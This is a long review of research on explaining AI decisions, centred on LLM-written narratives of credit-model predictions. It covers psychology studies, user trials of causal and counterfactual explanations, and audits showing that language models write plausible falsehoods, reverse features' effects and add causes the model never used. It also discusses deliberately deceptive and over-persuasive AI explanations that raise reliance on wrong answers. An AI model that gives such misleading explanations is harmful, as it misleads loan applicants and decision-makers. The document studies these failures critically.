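Adding a cause to a claim can make it seem more likely, even though more then has to happen for the claim to be true. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. The typical estimate was around 2.2%. Other participants estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood on that scale, and their typical estimate was around 3.1%. Every flood in California is also a flood in North America, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Psychologists call this error the conjunction effect. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

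Credit narratives can be tempting in the same way. "We refused the loan because your low balance pointed to trouble managing money" may well sound more convincing than "We refused the loan because your balance was low", but it adds a claim about what the low balance meant.

Timing alone can also create an impression of cause. Robert Thorstad and Phillip Wolff had an actor stand at the back of a lift and spread his hands each time the doors began to close. At the same moment, a second actor, out of sight, pressed the call button, so the doors reopened. In most of their explanations afterwards, passengers indicated that the first actor had opened the doors. They were less sure when the researchers asked what they had ultimately concluded, so reflection partly corrected the impression.

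People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings started high, fell after participants tried to explain step by step how each device works, and fell again after a diagnostic question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues later found the same illusion among users of a system that predicts whether borrowers will default.

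The illusion is common for devices and natural processes but tends not to appear for stories. People who think they know a plot can usually retell it. This could make a letter that explains a credit model's decision as a story especially deceptive, because a reader who can easily repeat the letter may think they understand the model. Asking the reader "What would the model have decided if you owned your home?" would show whether they understand the model or only remember the letter.

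People make similar mistakes about themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in 1977 in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

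Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. They cited experiments in which people's explanations of themselves resembled the guesses of outsiders, who had no access to their thoughts. Such an explanation is right when the plausible cause is also the real one, but even then the speaker may have no better grounds for it than a stranger would.

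The stocking experiment shows that a sincere person's account of their own behavior can be wrong. This undermines one reason for trusting a language model's self-explanation, which is that it sounds like the account a sincere person would give. The experiment is not direct evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Which explanations of AI people prefer

Most of these experiments concern people, diseases or devices. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested preferences for explanations of a self-driving car. They made 14 short animated clips of traffic, and 54 people each wrote about a blue car's behaviour in seven of them. The prompts asked for different kinds of text:

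- **Purpose:** why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- **Mechanism:** how the situation influenced the car to take these actions.
- **Counterfactual:** what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated the texts. Texts about purpose and mechanism scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones on a measure that combined how satisfying, complete and detailed they seemed. Whatever the prompt, the best predictor of a high rating was how much a text seemed to address the car's goals, desires or intentions. Texts that gave more causes also scored higher. In one clip, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. A text that explained this as an attempt to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while one that said the zebra crossing had influenced the car "a bit" averaged 2.

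The comparison was not quite fair to counterfactuals. The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, but the raters judged the resulting texts as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did, so a text could follow the prompt well and still be rated poorly. In earlier studies of simpler systems, people were more satisfied with "if" explanations than with "because" explanations, so the ranking seems to depend on the task.

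Gyevnar and colleagues told half the writers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters found in the texts. Even when the prompt asked only for a description of the car's actions, 38% of the answers contained wording about purpose. People evidently find it easy to talk about a machine as if it had intentions, which is the social attribution that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Gyevnar and colleagues also see a risk that, after an accident, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by describing the car as though it were a human driver.

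The ratings cannot show whether people prefer *faithful* accounts of purpose. The writers were explaining what they saw in a clip rather than how any particular driving model worked, so there was no model for their texts to be faithful to. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they collected only subjective measures, and they leave open whether accounts of purpose help anyone predict what a car will do.

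Preferences also change with the decision being explained. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had respondents choose repeatedly between a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important features as explanations of the same decision. Their first study, with 216 respondents, covered targeted advertisements and refused loans. The second, with 960, covered granted and refused bank loans for a laptop or a house.

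For advertisements and approved loans, respondents liked rankings of the features that had counted towards the outcome better than counterfactuals. Ramon and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to do better after a refusal, since that is when they describe how to get a good outcome. The results for refused loans fit this prediction only in that rankings lost their advantage, as there was no significant difference between the two.

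Respondents generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three, which weighs against using Lombrozo's finding to justify keeping refusal letters as short as possible. The letters by Van den Bulck and colleagues draw on three scores. Respondents also wanted specific features in explanations of loans but broader categories in explanations of advertisements.

None of the options was a story, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer stories to lists. The respondents were also choosing for a fictional customer, and someone whose own mortgage application has just failed may choose differently.

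### Is ease of understanding a reason to use stories?

People's preferences help a designer predict which explanations readers will finish, remember and believe. They can also be weak evidence of truth, as when simple explanations really are more likely, but that depends on where the explanations come from. When researchers ask a language model for a plausible story, as Martens and colleagues did, a capable model will produce one whether the scores behind it are right or wrong, so readers can learn very little about the credit model from the story's plausibility.

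Defenders of stories can reply that they value stories for being easy to understand, and don't treat that as evidence that a story is true. They can argue that an accurate table is useless to an applicant who can't read it, so a clear story is better even if it is a little less exact. Cedro and Martens add that explicit connecting words can help people read faster, remember more and understand more accurately.

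Those benefits are real, but the experiments test how well readers understand the text. An applicant may fully understand the sentence "renting softened the initial concern" and still be wrong about the model, if housing had no effect on the rating. Ease of reading then makes matters worse, because the applicant will remember the false link and may plan around it. The applicant also cannot easily catch the mistake, because they can check whether the bank has their balance right but not what the model did with it.

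So ease of reading is a good reason to choose between two explanations whose causal claims have passed the same tests, but not to add a causal link that nobody has tested. A tested claim can often be as easy to read as an invented one. For example, "With a guarantor, we would have approved this loan" is short and states a cause and an outcome, which is how the mock jurors were already thinking when they imagined extra guards in the mall.

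## User studies: whether causal explanations improve understanding and decisions

An explanation can succeed with a reader in four ways. An applicant who is refused credit may get a letter that gives her low balance as the reason. She may like the letter, understand it well enough to repeat it, use it to predict what the credit model would do if her balance were higher, or use it to make better decisions about, for example, whether to apply again. A letter can achieve the first two without the others. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

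### Which explanations people like

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys on stories that GPT-4 wrote. The first used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. Eighty-two people wrote their own explanations of the mistakes and compared them with GPT-4's. When the prompt included which part of the image had changed the label after blurring, 75.4% rated GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own. Without that information, the figure was 66.8%.

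Martens and colleagues tested both figures against 50%, which is too low a baseline. Respondents could prefer their own story, prefer GPT-4's or call the two similar, and the last two answers both counted in GPT-4's favour, so random answers would give about 67%. For the lighthouse, the answers split evenly into thirds, yet the test still gave a significant result for GPT-4. The stories that GPT-4 wrote without the blurring result were therefore about as convincing as the guesses of people who knew nothing about the classifier.

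The second and third surveys covered stories based on SHAP scores. Each respondent saw two predictions, each with a story, and judged whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. The 66 lay respondents found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and the 36 data scientists in 77.8%. The data scientists also had the scores and a plot of them, so they could compare each story with its source, which may partly explain why they were harder to convince. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. One complaint was that a story was "postulating beyond the facts".

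Only 38.9% of the data scientists agreed that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding of a prediction, but 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience. These figures don't measure whether anyone's understanding improved.

These surveys don't show that prose is especially good at increasing trust, either. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visuals and language as explanations of an optimisation system. All three raised the total score on a trust questionnaire, but language significantly raised scores on only one of the questionnaire's six subscales, compared with five for rules.

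People can also trust explanations that contain almost no information, which psychologists call placebic. An invented example is "We refused the loan because our model recommended refusal." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several studies of such explanations. In one, placebic explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often with a placebic explanation than with none. A third study found that placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Still, the effect occurs often enough that a high trust rating is poor evidence that an explanation was informative.

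### What the comprehension questions tested

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues is the most relevant to understanding, because most of its questions had right answers. Sixty-eight lay people answered four kinds of question about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot, each time about a different applicant.

| Task | Correct with stories | Correct with plots |
|---|---|---|
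| Choose the best one-sentence summary of why the applicant got this rating | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Work out how a change in two features would probably affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that corresponds to the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan as a bank employee (scored by agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions are statistically significant, and the 5.9-point difference on the third is not.

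The 50-point gap on the first question is large, but the prompt had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary. Someone reading a story could look for the option closest to its last sentence, while someone reading a plot had to compose a summary from a row of bars. The result is good evidence that stories get their main point across. It is weaker evidence that people understood the credit model, because the summary could be wrong. (One of the stories that Martens and colleagues print has the applicant living in his own house, although the table lists him as renting.)

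The third question is explicitly about the text or the plot, so a reader could answer it correctly without learning anything true about the model.

Only the second question was about what the model would do with different inputs, and stories did better on it too, by 16.2 points. Martens and colleagues state that the right answers were based on the model's behaviour, but they do not describe changing the two features and running the model again. If they worked out the answers from the SHAP scores, this question also tested understanding of the explanation rather than of the model. A feature's SHAP score does not predict what will happen when the feature changes. The two bank rules, for example, produced identical scores but required opposite advice.

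The fourth question measured whether respondents agreed with the model, not whether they made good decisions. They had to imagine a bank that accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness, so they could understand the model's rating perfectly and still decide differently. Nobody checked their decisions against whether the borrowers repaid. The identical scores show that stories brought people no closer to the model's decision than plots did, but they do not show whether either format would help a loan officer.

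People's impressions of their own performance were also unreliable. In the same survey, 72.1% favoured the stories for speed, but respondents took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot.

### "Because" and "if"

A better test of understanding is to take the explanation away and ask people to predict the system's output on new cases. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, did this with a simulated app that uses five facts, such as a person's weight and the units they drank, to estimate whether they are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases, seeing the app's answer after each one, and then judged 40 more without seeing its answers.

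One of the three groups read causal explanations of the app's answers, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Another read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The third read only that John was over the limit. Over both sets of cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was significant. If causal explanations helped at all, the benefit was too small for this experiment to detect.

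People also gave the causal explanations the lowest average ratings for satisfaction and trust, significantly below the counterfactual ones and slightly below no explanation at all. This is some evidence against the view that people are drawn to any text that gives a cause. Warren and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be low because a single causal sentence only repeated the number of units, which was already on the screen. The counterfactual sentence added a value that would have changed the result, so its advantage may come from this extra fact rather than from the word "if".

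In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the causal and counterfactual explanations more alike. A causal explanation might be that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, and a counterfactual one that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. Neither gives the number of units that would have changed the result. Across four experiments, 731 participants rated the helpfulness of 16 such explanations and then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

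In the first experiment, participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but they predicted the app's decisions equally well after either kind of explanation. In the second, participants imagined that each new case described them and decided whether they would be prepared to drive. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations, but the difference in rated helpfulness was not quite significant this time.

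Participants made better decisions after counterfactual explanations when the person in the case was under the limit, and after causal explanations when the person was over it. In both situations, the better explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit. Celar and Byrne suggest that people pay more attention to an explanation that refers to a bad outcome. If that carried over to lending, "refused because" might be at least as useful to a refused applicant as "approved if", but none of the participants was applying for a loan. The experiments also had no group without explanations, so they cannot show that either kind was better than no explanation.

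Celar and Byrne also gave some participants the same cases presented as judgements about whether a chemical was safe to handle, with technical names for the features. People correctly predicted 66% of the app's decisions about alcohol but only 56% of those about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

In the last two experiments, the app got every case wrong and the explanations matched its errors, so in them drinking less might put someone over the limit. People in the alcohol version rated these explanations as less helpful than people in the chemical version did. They agreed with the app only 42% to 43% of the time, worse than guessing. They had apparently kept answering as if the app were sensible, despite seeing 16 examples of it getting cases wrong. A good score in a familiar subject can therefore reflect what people already knew about the subject more than what they learned about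 the app.

With chemicals, participants agreed with the app 52% to 53% of the time and had no background knowledge to help them spot the reversal. Refused applicants are in between, since they know something about debt but very little about how the bank's model uses the facts on their form.

### When people follow the model

People often see a prediction and its explanation together and have to decide whether to go along with the prediction. Researchers call going along with it *reliance*, and going along with it when it is wrong *over-reliance*. More reliance can improve decisions even if people are no better at recognising mistakes. Suppose there are two options, the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow it at rate *r* when it is right and rate *w* when it is wrong. Then

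share of correct decisions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an explanation makes people follow the model 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points. That is no change if the model is right half the time, a gain of 5 points if it is right 75% of the time, and a gain of 9 points if it is right 95% of the time. As models become more accurate, explanations that merely persuade people will therefore look more helpful in trials that measure only correct decisions. To find out whether readers can tell good predictions from bad ones, researchers must report *r* and *w* separately.

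In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read its explanation, written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote these explanations without SHAP scores, so they were self-explanations. Its predictions were right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters for incomes.

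Marusich and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, predicting that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate, increase reliance and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and there was no good evidence of an effect on the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance differed, but not in the order they had predicted. It was significantly higher with neutral narratives than with predictions alone, but the increase with the persuasive style was not significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme style.

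Marusich and colleagues also ran exploratory analyses to understand why more reliance had not produced more correct decisions. With explanations, people followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. People also took longer to respond after extremely persuasive explanations. Fewer people beat GPT-4o's accuracy with the two persuasive styles (about 23%) than with neutral narratives or no narrative (about 31%), but this difference was not significant. These exploratory findings need to be confirmed in a new trial.

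The lack of an effect on accuracy fits earlier work. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often gave no benefit beyond the prediction itself. But they also cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions, so the effect may depend on the task.

### A trial in favour of explanations

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In their pre-registered trial, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the researchers chose cars for which the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also read a short explanation of the advice.

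Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points, a significant gain in Mishra and colleagues' preregistered one-sided test. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

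Anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, whereas the best group in the trial averaged 66.9%. Explanations moved people a little closer to accepting everything, which helped in this task. A defender of narratives could argue that people need this when the model is better than they are, but a bank could get the same benefit by telling its staff how often the model is right. The extra reliance also harms applicants whom the model misjudges, because they depend on a loan officer being willing to overrule it.

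### Arguments for and against an answer

In the trial by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so accepting more of them brought no benefit by itself. The 125 participants had finished high school, and they judged answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The answers came from the language model DeepSeek-R1, and each group of 25 people saw something different alongside them:

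| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | No explanation |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. Their figures don't quite support this. People shown the reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers than people shown no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 21 points, the same as for people shown arguments on both sides. The case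 for two-sided arguments is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them, which matters most when a wrong answer does serious harm. Even that is uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a seven-point difference could easily arise by chance.

The last column shows whether people thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest rating to one-sided arguments, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote after seeing an answer that a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced. They gave the lowest rating to the reasoning trace that DeepSeek-R1 generated on the way to that answer. People were evidently rating how well the text made sense of the answer, since they had no way to judge where the answer came from.

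### False explanations and visible flaws

People also over-rely on language models when looking up facts. In a pre-registered experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared responses from a fictional model called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

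People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so they do use an explanation's content when it has a flaw they can see. This protection is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. With a model that writes more consistently, readers would see fewer contradictions to warn them, even though the explanations could be just as false.

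Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied deliberately false explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. In their experiment, 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label of true or false, and others also read a reason that GPT-3 had written. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines labelled true by about 0.3 points more than the label alone did, and lowered belief in true headlines labelled false by about 0.7 points more.

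False reasons worked less well on false headlines when the conclusion didn't follow from them. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. The reasons in this experiment concerned facts a reader could look up, not how a model works.

One remedy is to make readers do some of the reasoning. The MIT Media Lab describes a study with 210 people in which an AI system turned its explanation into a question. People spotted logically flawed statements more accurately with these questions than with ordinary causal explanations or no feedback. Such questions can help someone notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but they don't give them a way to check whether a premise about how a model works internally is true.

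### Narratives written from SHAP scores

Few of these trials tested the kind of narrative that Martens and colleagues proposed. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested it in five experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative. Narratives did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. In one, they appeared to make judges worse at noticing unusual inputs on which the forecast was unreliable.

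Lukassen and colleagues also tried a placebic control, and concluded that the presence of text, whatever its content, raised the judges' confidence. However, all the judges were language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) standing in for lay readers. The results are a good reason to repeat the tasks with people, but they are not evidence of how people would perform.

### Correct predictions from a false explanation

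Even a clear improvement in people's predictions would not show that an explanation was true. In the earlier bank example, the model looks only at age, and the renters are exactly the applicants under 25. A letter that gives renting as the cause of a rating is false, but someone who believes it will correctly predict the rating of every applicant in the bank's records and so get a perfect score for simulatability.

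Warren and colleagues verified that the causal claim in each explanation was true of the app before any participant read it. To write each explanation, they changed one fact about a drinker, such as the number of units, and recalculated until the result crossed the legal limit. Marusich and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Palod and colleagues measured how people responded to explanations but did not test whether the reasons in them had produced the predictions. Kim and colleagues state that they make no assumption about this, because their explanations describe why an answer is correct and not necessarily why the model gave it.

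A user study can tell a true explanation from a false one only if it includes cases where the two lead to different predictions. At the bank, one such case would be a 22-year-old who owns her home. Readers who believe the letter about renting will expect a low-risk rating, and readers who know the rating depends on age will expect a high-risk one. A researcher has to run the model on her application to find out who is right, and that run tests the explanation even if no one has read it.

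## Audits that compare the narrative with the scores it was written from

A researcher can also check whether a narrative is faithful to the feature scores behind it by comparing the two. This doesn't require asking readers or running the credit model. Software can do the comparison, so a bank could check every letter before sending it.

### How an extraction audit works

The scores are numbers and the narrative is prose, so one has to change form before anyone can compare them. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, have a language model turn the prose back into a table:

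1. One language model gets the four features with the largest SHAP scores and writes a story of about ten sentences. The prompt tells it to make clear how important each feature was and which way it pushed, and to suggest why.
2. A second language model gets the story and a list of all the features, but not the scores. For each feature in the story, it records the rank, the sign (whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down), the value, and any *assumption*, meaning a reason that the story adds for the effect.
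3. A program compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table.

The program calculates accuracy separately for ranks, signs and values:

accuracy = extracted items that match the table ÷ all extracted items

An invented refusal letter reads, "The main problem was the length of your loan, 48 months. Your critical credit history also counted against you, because it suggests trouble with debts. Your low balance added a little more risk."

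| Feature and value | SHAP table | Extracted from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length, 48 months | 1st, raises risk | 1st, raises risk, 48 months |
| Balance, 120 euros | 2nd, raises risk | 3rd, raises risk, no figure |
| Credit history, critical | 3rd, lowers risk | 2nd, raises risk, critical |

Rank accuracy is 1/3, because swapping two features counts as two errors. Sign accuracy is 2/3. Value accuracy is 2/2, because "low" is not a figure and is not counted, so a vague letter can avoid value errors. The second language model also records the assumption that a critical history "suggests trouble with debts", but the table contains nothing to compare it with.

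### How reliable the extraction is

To test the audit, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP scores among the features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write a story from each. The audit flagged all 60 stories. The researchers also ran it on 60 stories that members of their team had written from correct tables. It flagged eight, seven of which contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, so it raised one false alarm among the 53 sound stories.

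This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because any shuffle misplaces at least two features, so each faulty story contained several errors that the audit could detect. The test doesn't show that the audit would detect a single reversed sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their own version more directly. They compared 100 extractions with the letters by hand and found 94 fully correct.

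### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a much larger audit. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, covering loans, promotions, school performance and law school admissions. At the end of October 2026, five language models wrote each person a letter about the three features with the largest scores.

| Language model | Signs correct | Ranks correct | Values correct |
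|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

Signs matter most to the recipient because a letter with a wrong sign presents a strength as a weakness or the reverse. If errors were independent, GPT-4o mini's sign accuracy of 71.2% would mean that only about 36% of its letters had all three signs right.

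In 86% of the errors, the letter presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, misdescribed more than half of the favourable features in this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores a *plausible falsehood*.

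Some of these falsehoods arose because a favourable fact sounded unfavourable. In German Credit, a "critical" credit history, no current account and no known savings can each lower the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. In the employment data, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which may well be true of employees in general.

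Other errors arose because the prompt contained no reason for the decision. In a third of the school cases, all three scores pointed towards passing, but the student still had to take remedial classes because a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to require them. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B explained these decisions by describing strengths as risks. Students who had never failed a class were told that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts instead, writing that employees with outside job offers had received few.

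These errors were more common for some groups than others, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini stated the sign of the most important feature correctly for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women, because more of the women had one to five years of experience.

The best models make almost no sign errors, so this problem should shrink as banks adopt better models. But a bank that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may choose a small model it can run there, and the small models made the most sign errors in this audit.

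### Why a language model departs from the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether stories follow the table of scores. They reversed the order and the signs of the scores before giving them to four language models, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to lower a football team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award. If the models had followed the table, almost every sign in their stories would have been reversed too. Ordinary mistakes would have restored the original sign in about 4% of cases, but the models restored it in 15% to 31%.

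In the student data, the language models most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had failed, where the reversed score was especially hard to explain. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that language models tend to favour what they learned in training over a table that contradicts it. This tendency led back to the original scores only because the researchers had altered the table. When a credit model really has learned something surprising, the same tendency produces a false explanation.

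The instructions can encourage this. Martens and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story", and when a score is surprising, the most plausible story may be one that reverses its sign. The loan story that gave a renter "their own house" also suggests that a model can write fluently while contradicting the table, though an extraction audit would catch this error as a wrong value. Better instructions help. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues replaced a short prompt with one that explained SHAP and asked for clear ranks and signs, sign accuracy rose for all four models, in one case from 76.8% to 95.8%.

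### Reasons that have no score

In the football example, a story might include the claim that a team's many fouls lowered its chances because "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". The negative score for fouls in the table supports the first half of this claim. The half after "because" is an assumption with no corresponding entry in the table. Yet it explains how fouls could matter, so it often supplies the causal link that readers remember.

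A letter can therefore get a perfect audit score and still be full of untested causal claims. The letter about the 48-month loan scored 100% for ranks, signs and values. It also told the applicant that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which had "raised concerns" about repayment. Neither statement appears in the SHAP table. The letter then advised asking for a loan closer to 18 months, and perhaps a smaller one, although the loan amount was not among the three scores in the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not report running the credit model with either change, and they do not ask for assumptions in their extraction prompt.

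Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted assumptions and tried to judge them by *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For instance, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them.

But perplexity did not rise consistently on the stories from reversed tables, where unreasonable assumptions should have been common. It fell for two of the four models, probably because those models had found sensible-sounding reasons for absurd claims. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) also found perplexity uninformative and dropped it. Even if perplexity worked, it would measure only plausibility.

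A story can also add a cause that the prediction model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues included each student's health in the prompt and stated that the prediction model had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of its letters to students in poor health and 1.8% of its letters to students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome. One letter said that very bad health could "significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school".

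Sign accuracy doesn't detect this error because it covers only the three features with the largest scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues found it by counting how often the letters mentioned health and then reading them. When they changed only the health rating in healthy students' prompts to "bad", the share of letters mentioning health rose from 2% to 44%. This confirms that the label made the language model mention health more often, but it doesn't test what caused the prediction, which stayed the same.

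### Counting causal phrases

Cedro and Martens measure how strongly a text presents itself as an account of causes and effects. They count 19 words and phrases, including "because", "due to", "so" and "therefore", and divide the count by the number of words to get a cause-effect ratio. The final score is

score = r ÷ (cause-effect ratio)²

where a lower score means a stronger narrative. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and describes how the text's perplexity changes as sentences accumulate. It is lower when the text quickly becomes more predictable, which they take as a sign that each sentence builds on the last. Squaring the ratio penalises texts with few causal phrases, and a text with none has no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

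Cedro and Martens have a reasonable case for this measure, given their complaint that lists don't give readers reasons. Their template-generated lists contained none of the 19 phrases in any of six datasets, so the measure detects one real difference between a list and a story. It also needs no survey, which makes it easy to repeat. They use it as one of seven measures of narrative quality and treat faithfulness to the scores as a separate question for audits like that of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues.

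As a measure of causation, though, it fails in both directions. A text can score well without explaining anything. Cedro and Martens wrote an empty explanation to show that standard measures of text quality are easy to fool, with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". It uses seven of the 19 phrases in 64 words, a ratio of about 0.109. Since r can't exceed 1, its score can't be higher than 1 ÷ 0.109², or about 84. Their story about the 22-year-old applicant scores about 223, so by their own measure, where lower is better, the empty text is the better causal narrative.

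The measure also misses causal claims that don't use the listed phrases. Another of their German Credit stories came from a prompt that asked for "cause-effect mechanisms". It has none of the 19 phrases, but it includes the claims that renting "contributed modestly" to a higher risk and that the length of the loan "nudged" the prediction towards bad credit. The scores for both features were towards lower risk. The story ends with the claim that the loan amount tipped the prediction towards higher risk, although the model had rated the applicant a good risk.

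Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of generating explanations and found no significant difference between any two of them on the measure. With six datasets, however, their test could detect only large differences.

### Checking and rewriting

The errors found in an audit can also be sent back to the language model that wrote the story, so that it can fix them. A study by He and Martens started with 100 stories from five datasets, deliberately chosen as the least accurate of four batches. In the simplest version of their system, one language model extracts the ranks, signs and values, a program reports which ones are wrong, and a language model rewrites the story with the SHAP table in its prompt. The system then repeats the check.

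When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both jobs, two rewrites reduced the number of flagged stories from 30 to 3 and raised sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%. When five language models voted on what each story claimed, one story remained flagged. Other models needed more guidance; DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 flagged stories when it received only a list of errors, but 5 when it also received instructions for fixing them.

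He and Martens then added a language model that suggested improvements to the story's flow. With this editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had 28 flagged stories after two rewrites, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. The editor's suggestions sometimes made the stories less accurate by grouping similar features together, which disturbed their order of importance, or by reversing a feature's effect to match common sense.

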